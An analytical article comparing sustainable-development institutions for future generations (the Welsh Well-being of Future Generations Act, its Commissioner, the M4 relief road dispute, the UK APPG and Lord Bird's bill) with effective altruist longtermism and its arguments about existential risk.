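# Government institutions for future generations and effective altruist longtermism

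## Sustainable development and longtermism: two accounts of what is owed to future people

In law and diplomacy, "future generations" means people who do not yet exist but will. By some estimates, nearly half of all written constitutions mention them, and several governments have set up offices or committees to look after their interests. In 2015, Wales made the well-being of future generations a legal duty for public bodies and created a Commissioner to oversee it. Members of the UK Parliament formed a group for future generations in 2017, and UN member states adopted a declaration on future generations in 2024.

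Longtermism starts from moral philosophy instead. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define it roughly as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Its best-known defenders belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and acts on the results. Some also hold strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions.

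Whether sustainable development and longtermism coincide depends on what officials and longtermists each think living people owe, to whom, and how much. The two programmes are easy to confuse because both groups use many of the same words.

### From the UN Charter to UNESCO's declaration

The governmental account is as old as the UN. In the Charter of 1945 the founding states promised to save "succeeding generations" from war, and a year later the parties to the international whaling convention recognised an interest in safeguarding natural resources for future generations. The UN Secretary-General's policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) lists dozens of later treaties and declarations that mention future generations, along with 394 General Assembly resolutions since 1961. These references became more frequent from 1972, when the UN held its conference on the human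 environment.

The best-known definition of sustainable development comes from the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, which in 1987 defined it as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". In *Our Future on Earth* (2020), Brundtland credits the commission's report with bringing the idea to presidents, prime ministers and finance ministers. The commissioners argued that sustainable development was necessary because living people borrow from the future without meaning to repay. People get away with this, they wrote, because those who come later "do not vote; they have no political or financial power".

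The Brundtland definition limits what the living may do. They may pursue their own needs so long as later people can still pursue theirs. It does not require anyone to make the future as good as possible, and what it requires does not depend on the number of future people. The definition also assumes that there will be future generations. If humanity died out, no later generation would have unmet needs, because there would be no later generations. Extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but the clause about future generations, read literally, gives no further reason to prevent it.

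UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) addresses human survival directly. In the preamble, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, declared that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". Article 1 makes the living responsible for safeguarding the needs and interests of present and future generations. Under Article 3 they should strive for "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and under Article 6 scientific progress should not impair the preservation of the human species. Governments had therefore recognised the importance of human survival more than a decade before the name "effective altruism" existed.

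The UNESCO declaration gives humanity's survival no priority over its other concerns. Its twelve articles also cover the human genome, cultural heritage, peace, education and freedom from discrimination, and states need only promote its ideals, mainly through education, training and information. In 2021 the United Nations conceded that decades of such recognition of future generations had "not necessarily resulted in meaningful steps".

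### The argument for longtermism

The philosopher MacAskill (2022), a founder of effective altruism, sets out three premises in *The case for longtermism*, a chapter of *What We Owe the Future*: future people matter, because they will exist and have lives that go well or badly; there may be vast numbers of them; and present decisions can change how their lives go. He adds that future people have no political power, a complaint the Brundtland commission also made.

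Longtermists usually take the moral premise to mean that future people matter as much as present people. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens". Even on this reading, the premises imply only that the long-term future is *a* key priority, which is the claim MacAskill defends in his book. One can accept that claim and still think that poverty or disease today matters just as much.

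*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021, now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*) states strong longtermism as two claims about the most important decisions people now face. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. The first claim is that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, meaning everything from about 100 years on. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both are claims about value, and a companion claim about duty holds that one ought to choose such options. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) points out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

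Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, as a benchmark for good done soon. They then look for spending that does more good than this after the first century. Because most effects of an action fade or become impossible to trace, Greaves and MacAskill look for states of the world that last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example because humanity would not evolve again. If humanity survives the present dangers, it may last a very long time.

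How long humanity will last and how many people will live are guesswork. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The "restricted" estimate is 10^14, or 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century. The "low" estimate of 10^18 and the main estimate of 10^24 both include some chance that humanity settles space or that there will be conscious digital beings.

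The choice of estimate for the number of future lives matters. With 10^14 lives, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on pandemic preparedness saves 0.02, both less than the same amount spent on bednets. Only work on the safety of artificial intelligence saves more than bednets, at 100 lives. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports that figure. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert one in a hundred such catastrophes. For anyone who expects humanity to stay on Earth, much of the case for strong longtermism therefore depends on a judgement about AI.

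### A one-in-a-million example

Suppose a government can buy a measure that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is that reduction multiplied by the number of lives at stake. In 2021 the United Nations projected that 10.9 billion people would be born later this century, so the measure would save an expected 10,900 lives. The longtermist estimates of the number of future people give a much higher figure.

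| Future lives counted | Basis of the number | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 billion | UN projection of births this century | 10,900 |
| 10^14 | A million years on Earth | 100 million |
| 10^18 | For instance, a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 trillion |
| 10^24 | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10^18 |

At the bednet price of $4,000 a life, the measure is worth about $44 million to a government that counts only births this century and $400 billion to one that counts 10^14 lives. Both counts assume about the same number of people per century, so nearly all of the gap comes from adding up 10,000 centuries instead of one. That sum is legitimate only if humanity can expect to last that long once it is past this danger. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the expected number of future people is so large, but Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the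 long term*, finds a reply by Chappell persuasive.

The calculation also depends on counting a life in the year 500,000 as much as a life now. If a planner instead gives each year's lives 1 per cent less weight than the previous year's, a steady 100 million births a year over a million years counts for about as much as 10 billion births today (100 million divided by 0.01). The measure then saves the equivalent of 10,000 lives, and the gap disappears. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. They answer that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being for its date alone, though only 38 per cent of the economists specialising in discounting agreed with that view in a survey they cite.

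Many people also object to letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Compared with saving a thousand people for certain, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion has a thousand times the expected value, but choosing it means the thousand die and almost certainly no one is saved. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one in a million is not tiny in this sense, because it is roughly the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and people sensibly wear seat belts. That reply seems right for a government but is weaker for a single donor, whose $10,000 might shift the odds by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill list the worry about tiny probabilities among the most likely ways their argument could fail.

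Another objection is that people may be unable to foresee effects so far off. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that expert forecasts of politics and economics often do little better than chance, that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and that there are hardly any historical examples of people who foresaw the results of their choices even centuries ahead. The usual reply is that the case for preventing extinction depends only on a good chance that humanity will still exist in the distant future, not on knowing what life will be like then. In Tarsney's models, the case for longtermism looks robust for someone content to maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

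Finally, a person who never exists may not have lost anything. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and extinction leaves no future person worse off. This objection removes both the 10,900 and the 100 million, since the births expected this century would not happen either. Greaves and MacAskill respond with a different example, in which a dictator uses advanced AI to entrench a bad regime permanently. Huge numbers of people would live under it, and sparing them that is a benefit on nearly any view. This reply defends longtermism but not the calculation in the table.

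### Ord's case for reducing existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord relies less on that sum. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. Ord estimates the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, including about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. These are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and a reasonable sceptic could arrive at a far lower total.

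Ord gives several reasons to care about existential catastrophe, and only one of them depends on trillions of future lives. Such a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. It would also squander what earlier generations built, and perhaps break an obligation to them. By neglecting the risk, humanity would be as imprudent as a reckless person. Humanity may also be the only intelligent life in the universe. The danger to people now alive is enough to make the risk a concern for governments. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 1,000 chance of everyone dying amounts to eight million expected deaths.

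### Five points of comparison

A government can want to prevent extinction without being longtermist, and longtermists may support an office for future generations for reasons its founders never had. Five points help distinguish sustainable development from longtermism.

One difference between the two accounts is how far ahead they look. Greaves and colleagues note that familiar calls for a long view mean planning for decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away. Most of the 10.9 billion births in the UN's projection fall inside what Greaves and MacAskill call the near future.

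The two accounts may also differ over who counts. In its 2023 brief, the United Nations defined future generations as all people who will come after us, and distinguished them from today's children and young people. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. UNESCO's Article 3, by contrast, forbids undermining "the nature and form of human life".

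The Brundtland commission chose to protect future people's ability to meet their needs. Longtermists usually speak of protecting humanity's survival and potential, which are distinct because a species might survive for ages in misery. Forethought's *Better Futures* therefore separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century from the value of the future after that. UNESCO's member states wanted to protect both needs and survival.

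The two accounts disagree most sharply about how much weight to give the future relative to the present. The United Nations says there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking future needs into account, so it does not say which should take priority if they conflict. Strong longtermists give priority to the future. In *The Long View*, Cargill and John (2021) summarise their position as the view that putting the future on a better path is "vastly more important" than anything that merely improves the world today. Weaker forms of longtermism leave open how much more or less the future should count.

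The sources differ on which problems come first. The UN brief begins with unkept promises to people alive today on peace, human rights and equality, and lists many dangers to future generations, from climate change and pollution to extinction-level threats. *The Long View* singles out pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI. *Longtermism*, a guide from the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that people often confuse longtermism with a call for more long-term planning, when its main upshot is urgent work on extinction risks.

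## Wales: a legal duty and a Commissioner, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Wales made the Brundtland definition of sustainable development a legal duty for its public bodies. A 2014 national conversation, "The Wales We Want", informed the law, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation. Jeff Cuthbert, the minister for communities and tackling poverty, introduced the bill in July 2014. The National Assembly for Wales, now the Senedd or Welsh Parliament, passed it in March 2015, according to Law Wales' official guide, *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. Most of it came into force in April 2016.

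### From goals to decisions

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* sets seven goals: a prosperous Wales, a resilient Wales, a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language, and a globally responsible Wales. Under the Act's definitions, a prosperous Wales must be low-carbon, respect the limits of the global environment, and offer skills and fair work. A resilient Wales has healthy ecosystems and the capacity to adapt to change, such as climate change.

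Section 3 requires each public body to "carry out sustainable development", which means improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. To do this, the body must publish objectives designed to maximise its contribution to each of the seven goals and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must also publish a statement with the objectives, explaining its choice of objectives, setting out steps and deadlines, and showing how it will allocate resources each year.

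Under section 5, bodies must seek to act in line with the Brundtland definition. To that end they must take account of five "ways of working":

- **Long-term:** weighing what people need now against keeping later needs within reach.
- **Prevention:** using resources to stop problems from arising or getting worse.
- **Integration:** considering how an objective affects the seven goals and other objectives, including those of other bodies.
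- **Collaboration:** working with others who could help to meet the objectives.
- **Involvement:** including people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the population.

Neath Port Talbot Council, for instance, ran focus groups, interviews and a survey with 1,694 responses before it drafted its objectives, according to *No time to lose* (2025), a report by the public spending watchdog Audit Wales.

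The duty now covers 55 bodies, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service. They include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire authorities and the National Library.

### What the Commissioner can and cannot do

Under Part 3 of the 2015 Act, the Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner after consulting a Senedd committee. The Commissioner serves for seven years as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". Sophie Howe, a former adviser to two first ministers, held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her.

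The Commissioner may advise public bodies, carry out research, monitor progress and review how well a body is safeguarding future generations. In a review, the Commissioner can demand information and make recommendations. The Commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

A body such as a council must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from a review, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative. Either way, it must publish a response, with reasons if it declines.

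Minnis describes the review as the Commissioner's strongest power. Howe used it twice in seven years, to examine public procurement in 2020 and the Welsh Government's use of the Act in 2022. Walker told a Senedd committee in February 2026 that he would announce the next review after that year's election.

The Commissioner also publishes a Future Generations Report before each Senedd election. Public bodies must take this report into account when they set or revise their objectives, but the duty to follow recommendations does not apply to it.

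The Auditor General for Wales, who heads Audit Wales, has a separate duty to examine, at least once in each Senedd term, whether each body has applied the section 5 principle in setting its objectives and taking steps to meet them.

### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision to test the Act concerned the Welsh Government's plan to relieve congestion on the M4 around Newport by building 23 kilometres of motorway to the south, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. A public inquiry under the inspector Bill Wadrup sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018.

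In *Full Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, Howe (2017) argued that the road was a 25-year-old solution that self-driving cars, flexible working and better public transport might soon make outdated, and that it might raise carbon emissions. She suspected that officials had chosen the road first and then applied the five ways of working to justify it. She wanted them to consider other ways to spend £1 billion, including the planned South Wales Metro.

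The officials had also looked decades ahead. They had designed the road for traffic 20 years on, assessed its economic effects over 60 years and considered flooding over 100. Howe mainly disputed their forecasts, but her own were open to doubt. She cited experts who thought that children born in 2017 would never drive a car, and evidence that traffic growth was slowing. Yet traffic on this stretch of the M4 rose 12.3 per cent between 2011 and 2016, according to BBC News' *M4 relief road*.

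The two sides also disagreed about what the Act meant. Counsel for the government told the inquiry that the ways of working allowed trade-offs between desirable goals. In a letter to the inspector, *The M4 Corridor Around Newport Public Local Inquiry*, Howe (2017) replied that economic benefits could not outweigh environmental or cultural harm. She argued that public bodies should give equal weight to present and future needs, and that a decision that failed to meet either would breach the duty.

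Howe's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Section 5 requires bodies to consider cases where a step helps one objective and harms another, so its drafters evidently expected conflicts. Bodies also need only *seek* to ensure that both sets of needs are met. Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* that the government called her criticisms "wholly unwarranted" in its closing submission.

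Wadrup sided with the government. He found a "compelling case" for the road, which he expected to return £1.56 for every pound spent. He accepted that it would significantly harm the Gwent Levels, but thought the planned replacement habitat would leave them larger and in better condition in the medium term. He also believed that a shorter and less congested motorway would reduce carbon emissions.

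In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme anyway. In his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019), he gave two reasons and treated each as sufficient. His cabinet had concluded in April that the road was unaffordable. He would have refused even with the money, because he gave more weight than Wadrup did to the damage to the Gwent Levels and their wildlife. By then ministers put the cost at £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019).

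Howe welcomed the decision and said she was pleased that the government had considered the needs of current and future generations. But Drakeford gave the Act little credit in his letter. He listed the government's well-being objectives among the things he had considered, and near the end he concluded in one short paragraph that refusing the road would not breach the Act. Ministers had told the inquiry that building the road would not breach it either. Howe's campaign may still have made the refusal easier politically, though others had opposed the road for longer. Friends of the Earth had brought an unsuccessful legal challenge in 2015.

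### Can anyone enforce the Act?

Three months before Drakeford's decision, parents in the Afan valley tried to use the Act to stop Neath Port Talbot Council from closing Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. They argued that the closure would damage the community, although the Act's seven goals include cohesive communities. Mrs Justice Lambert refused them permission to bring the case. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reported that she held the Act's duty to be "deliberately vague, general and aspirational", and said judicial review was not the way to enforce it. The parents' barrister, Rhodri Williams, called the law "toothless".

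According to 11KBW (2019), the chambers of the council's barristers, the court also found that the council had complied with its obligations, so the parents would have lost even if individuals could enforce the Act. The case is therefore a poor test of what would happen to a body that plainly ignored the law.

Stokes and Smyth (2024) note in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* that three High Court judges in two cases have considered the Act unenforceable through judicial review. They argue that this view is too sweeping, because the Act contains several kinds of duty. A court could easily tell whether a body has published objectives. It could also strike down a decision if the body had ignored the five ways of working altogether. But if the body had considered them and given them little weight, a judge would normally intervene only if the decision was irrational.

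This argument supports enforcing the Act's procedures more than its aims. A council that lost such a case could consider the long term properly and still close the school. Stokes and Smyth suggest that litigation may not matter anyway, because the reporting duties and the Commissioner's reviews make public bodies politically answerable, which may change how officials work over time.

### Evidence of changed habits

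Ten years after the Act was passed, the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found that it had changed some habits. He wrote in his 2025 report that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term plans and affecting daily decisions. Most bodies had made their well-being objectives part of their main corporate strategy. Bannau Brycheiniog National Park Authority, for example, had drawn up a vision for the next 25 years.

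He also found bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit thought. Some had objectives that appeared unconnected to their daily work, and health bodies in particular still had much to improve. Of four new regional committees of councils, only two had published objectives by the legal deadline. He concluded overall that the Act was not producing the "system-wide change" its makers had intended, partly because bodies had yet to apply it properly to budgets, staffing and buildings. This is the best evidence available on the Act's effects, since it rests on audits of individual bodies over five years. It supports the claim that habits are changing only in some bodies.

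Walker reached a similar assessment in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), reporting strong support for the Act among public servants but finding that bodies did not always use their objectives to guide their work. The report's 50 recommendations included targets for nature, a national food resilience plan and protected funding for prevention.

By July 2026, 50 bodies, or 89 per cent of those covered, had responded to the report. Walker's office counted 22 per cent of recommendations as adopted and another 30 per cent as accepted, with many more accepted "in principle". These figures appear in *Cymru Can*, a briefing by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales for the new Welsh Government. They are a reasonable measure of whether bodies pay attention to the Commissioner, but a weaker one of whether the Act changes decisions, because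 a body may accept a recommendation it would have followed anyway. A more telling result is that all 13 public services boards, which are local partnerships, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the report.

In March 2026 the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee published *Fit for the Future?* (2026), its review of the Act. The committee found that progress had been slow and mixed and that the Act lacked the power to hold bodies to account, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). It called for reform before the next election in 2030, though it judged the Commissioner's office good value for money. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member and former counsel general, warned that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise" and lacked enforcement power, the Caerphilly Observer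 reported. The committee also heard that the Act's budget was laughable.

The critics and the defenders are both partly describing the effects of broad goals, which let very different bodies apply the Act to their own work but also let a reluctant body claim compliance without changing much. Duties to publish and explain can embarrass such a body only if people are paying attention, and the committee found that public awareness of the Act remained low.

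Reform became more likely after the Senedd election of May 2026. Walker's briefing lists commitments for the new government, including a promise by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, to review the Act and make sure it delivers measurable change. Crompton had asked for a review in 2020 and again in 2025. Walker also supports one, and his *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) proposes new ways for the parliament itself to strengthen long-term governance.

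### How close is the Act to longtermism?

The Act's practical horizon is much shorter than a longtermist's. Its seven goals describe Wales in 2050. Walker has spoken of improving lives "in 25, 50, 100 years into the future – and more", a phrase that appears in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' guide to the law, *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The longest period in the M4 evidence, 100 years for flooding, ends about when Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins.

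The Act mainly serves the people of Wales, living and unborn. It requires public bodies to improve the well-being of Wales, and its goal of a globally responsible Wales adds a duty to take account of global well-being. Longtermists would see no reason to favour one country's descendants over another's.

The Act protects the ability of future people to meet their needs, along with things many Welsh people value now, such as the Welsh language. Neither its goals nor its five ways of working mention human survival. They also give officials no method for comparing a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe with a certain benefit today, the comparison central to the case for strong longtermism.

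Howe's position on the weight of the future is close to the opposite of strong longtermism. She wanted present needs and future needs to count equally as two sets, however many people each set contains, so under her reading of the Act the future could never outweigh the present. Greaves and MacAskill instead add up individual lives, which means a large enough future can outweigh the present almost entirely.

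The Commissioners' priorities differ from those of longtermists as well. In the 2025 report Walker put climate change, the loss of nature and growing inequality first. His July 2026 briefing is subtitled "The Long View", also the title of Cargill and John's longtermist collection, but it does not mention pandemics or human extinction. It mentions artificial intelligence once, beside food, as an area of focus in his work on the economy. The briefing is about the Act itself, and others in the series cover individual ministers' portfolios.

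Limited devolved powers explain some of this, since defence is the UK government's responsibility. They do not explain the omission of pandemics, because health is devolved and Public Health Wales is subject to the duty. The Act would allow that agency to make pandemic preparedness an objective, and the Act's emphasis on prevention would support doing so.

The Act also originated outside effective altruism. Law Wales's account of the bill mentions only ministers, and Antoniw recalled that the bill was first about sustainability and gained the language of future generations when nobody could define sustainability.

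## Longtermists and the UK Parliament, 2017 to 2026

At Westminster, the push to protect future generations came partly from people worried about existential risk. In October 2017, Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is a registered group of MPs and peers with no formal powers or public funding. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supported the students and hosted their secretariat. They followed a suggestion by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, whose research paper treated better policy for future generations as a way to reduce existential risk.

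The group launched in Parliament in January 2018 with 18 members, including the astronomer Lord Martin Rees, as CSER reported. Its student founders wanted to combat short-termism in politics and focus on "extreme technological risks affecting the long-long term", according to an article that CSER quotes.

Effective altruists helped to pay for the group. Its funders in 2019 and 2020 included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two backers of work on existential risk, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, Brian and Hilton (2021) put the cost of running the group for the 13 months to June 2021 at £63,500, most of it for staff.

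The money turned a student project into a working secretariat. Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, according to a December 2025 retrospective by Sam Hilton, who did most of the secretariat's work in that period. By June 2021 the group had 108 members, including 38 from Labour and 29 from the Conservatives.

### Lord Bird's bill

The group's most ambitious campaign was for a UK version of the Welsh Act. Its leader was Lord Bird, the group's co-chair and a co-founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people. In a June 2021 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021), Bird told the Lords that he had come into the House to prevent poverty and that his bill was "stolen from our Welsh colleagues".

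According to the UK Parliament's record, Bird had introduced a first version in January 2020, with a single UK commissioner and duties on companies. Ministers declined to support it. The group's staff then helped to redraft it for a Parliament with a large Conservative majority, and the new version dropped the duties on companies. By one supporter's count, though, only three or four of the roughly 100 organisations behind the bill could plausibly call themselves effective altruist.

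The core of the *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, as Bird introduced it in the UK Parliament in May 2021, comes from Welsh law. Clause 3 repeats the Brundtland definition of sustainable development. The bill would require public bodies to carry out sustainable development, publish objectives and take account of ways of working much like those in Wales. Bird left the wellbeing goals to a public consultation.

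The bill goes further than the Welsh Act on risk. Within a year of each general election, ministers would have to publish a report on risks over at least the next 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability risks", and each department's plans for dealing with them. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, would have to estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". A public body proposing a change in policy, spending or tax would have to assess the change's effects on future generations over at least the next 25 years, or explain why it saw no need to. It would not have to publish the assessment or explanation for defence and national security measures, which could include decisions about nuclear weapons.

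Bird (2021) wrote in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Explanatory Notes* that the risk report would improve the country's preparedness for existential risk, and complained that the National Risk Register looked only two years ahead. The bill's clauses never use the term "existential risk", and explanatory notes carry little legal weight. A minister could probably have met the reporting duty with a competent report on floods, pandemics and power cuts.

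Bird also tried to fix the Welsh Act's weak enforcement. He proposed that a new Future Generations Commission could take a public body to court, that any person could sue, and that a judge could impose a fine. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, welcomed these powers in the June debate. He thought short-term electoral pressures would prevail without them.

The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022. In Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022), a Labour peer recalled that 36 members had spoken at the second reading and very few had objected. The bill reached the Commons on 8 February, according to the UK Parliament's bill page, and went no further. Bird introduced it again in July 2022, but it lapsed with that session too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill 2022-23*.

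The simplest explanation for the bill's failure is that the government did not want it. Private members' bills rarely become law, and they depend on ministers to make time for them. A minister had dismissed the first version as another quango, another committee and another box to tick. The Attorney General's office later told the group that existing mechanisms were sufficient.

Some effective altruists also opposed the bill. In *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Larks and Myers (2022) supported the bill's aims but feared that it would harm the people it was meant to protect. They complained that it neglected existential risk, and doubted that a public consultation would lead to anything beyond the existing concerns of well-off voters. They argued that it would be better to reduce existential risk through an institution designed for that purpose, and suggested starting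 from a proposal for a government chief risk officer.

Larks and Myers also worried about the Brundtland definition because "without compromising", read strictly, could forbid a large benefit today that slightly harms later people. They thought this would be "profoundly damaging to welfare", and that opponents of new roads and railways would exploit it. The strict reading is not very plausible, since clause 3 requires bodies only to *seek* to protect later needs and clause 7 requires them to balance short-term needs against long-term ones. But vague duties invite litigation, which this bill, unlike the Welsh Act, would have allowed.

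Their Welsh example is weaker. They say the Act led to the cancellation of a road, evidently the M4 relief road, whose benefits far exceeded its costs, but Drakeford gave the Act little credit for that decision.

Defenders of the bill, which had more than 40 clauses, replied that nobody knows for certain how to fix political short-termism, and that clear goals with independent oversight were a reasonable guess.

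### Claims of impact and what became of them

Brian and Hilton claimed two policy successes for the year to June 2021, in addition to a House of Lords committee on risk planning that Rees had successfully called for in 2020. They estimated that the group produced about one success for every £35,000 spent.

In Scotland, Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and a vice-chair of the group, drafted a resolution for a future generations law with the staff's help. Her party's conference passed it in November 2020, and the SNP's manifesto then promised a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development" bill. The staff had wanted "future generations" in the title and believed charities had preferred the older language. Patrick Harvie, a Green politician who joined the government, became responsible for appointing a commissioner. Brian and Hilton gave the group 95 per cent of the credit and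 saw little chance that it would have happened otherwise.

The other success was the government's promise in March 2021 to review its approach to risk assessment. A month earlier, Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who also worked for the secretariat, had launched a paper they had written on the lessons of Covid-19 for risk management. Brian and Hilton claimed 85 per cent of the credit for the promise, but thought there was a 33 per cent chance that it would have happened anyway. They had some evidence for their part in it, including a letter in which the deputy national security adviser said that Hilton's work had contributed.

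Almost five years later, Hilton reviewed what had come of these promises. Government risk assessment had improved in ways that were "incremental, although not transformative", though some changes may not be public. Scotland had made minimal progress. Ministers were working concern for future generations into policy by other means, but a commissioner now looked "somewhat unlikely". The 95 per cent was therefore credit for a promise that remained unfulfilled.

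Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, mentions a plan to get the findings of an inquiry into long-term policymaking into party manifestos for the 2024 election. The inquiry included interviews with former ministers and heads of the civil service, but the group never published it. By 2023 Baylon was running the secretariat alone, and when a family emergency took her away in early 2024, there was nobody to replace her. The group lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025, and in December it held one jointly with a foresight group in Ukraine's parliament. Hilton has left, but Baylon still works with the group and plans to rewrite the inquiry.

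Hilton is still proud of the work but thinks more of it should have focused on specific risks. By their own rough estimates, staff spent about a quarter of their time in the year to June 2021 on the campaign for Bird's bill, which failed, and about an eighth on the risk management paper, which seems to have helped change government policy. This supports Hilton's view, but two cases don't prove much, and a bill can shift opinion without passing.

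Under Baylon the group turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, and Hilton also wondered whether effective altruist funders had for a time paid for work that did not match their interests. All of this is a participant's own assessment, written partly for funders. Hilton had little reason to invent the admissions, so they are more convincing than the claims of success.

### Four reforms for the long term

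Longtermists have also asked for much larger changes to government. John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter of *The Long View*, propose four. The first three, they think, governments could adopt now:

- **Research institutions inside government** would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the expected effects of policy. They would choose their own topics, and legislators might have to read and answer them.
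- **Futures assemblies** would bring together 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid about as much as legislators, to advise on behalf of future generations for terms of about two years.
- **Posterity impact assessments** would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. Officials would count harms centuries away at full weight.
- **A legislative house for future generations** would replace the usual upper house, and no bill could become law without its consent. Its members, also chosen by lot, would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

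John and MacAskill call the fourth proposal speculative and expect it to take decades or centuries. They note that Hungary and Israel created powerful commissioners for future generations and got rid of them within a few years, which suggests that strong institutions do not easily survive a change of government.

Most of these ideas are older than longtermism. John and MacAskill say their proposal for research institutions owes much to the political theorist Simon Caney, and their account of why governments neglect the future draws on Caney and on Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. Ireland had already used citizens' assemblies, one of which prompted its referendum on abortion. Posterity assessments extend the environmental assessments that many governments require, and John and MacAskill cite Bird's bill as a precedent. Bird also has a chapter in the same book.

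None of the four reforms is specifically about extinction. A supporter of sustainable development could back the first three without accepting any claim about trillions of future lives. The clearest sign of longtermism is how far ahead the reforms look. Bird would have required assessments to look at least 25 years ahead, while John and MacAskill want no end date.

Jess Riedel criticised the proposals as naive about public choice, the branch of economics that studies how politicians, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests. Riedel asked how the research institutions would resist capture by groups with short-term interests, and why governments should run them when they could give grants to universities instead. John and MacAskill suggest safeguards, such as letting professional associations pick the researchers, but those associations have interests too. The objection is even more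 serious for the upper house, because the people who set its performance targets would hold great power and future people could not complain about the targets chosen.

### The cost-benefit case

Other longtermists would use cost-benefit analysis, as governments already do, rather than change the constitution. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, usually valuing the benefits by what people now alive would pay for them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), argue that this method already justifies far more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter.

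Shulman and Thornley begin with a problem for strong longtermism. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a minuscule cut in extinction risk justifies extreme sacrifices by the living. A government that believed this might pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to fund these measures by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would vote it out. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use this argument to set policy.

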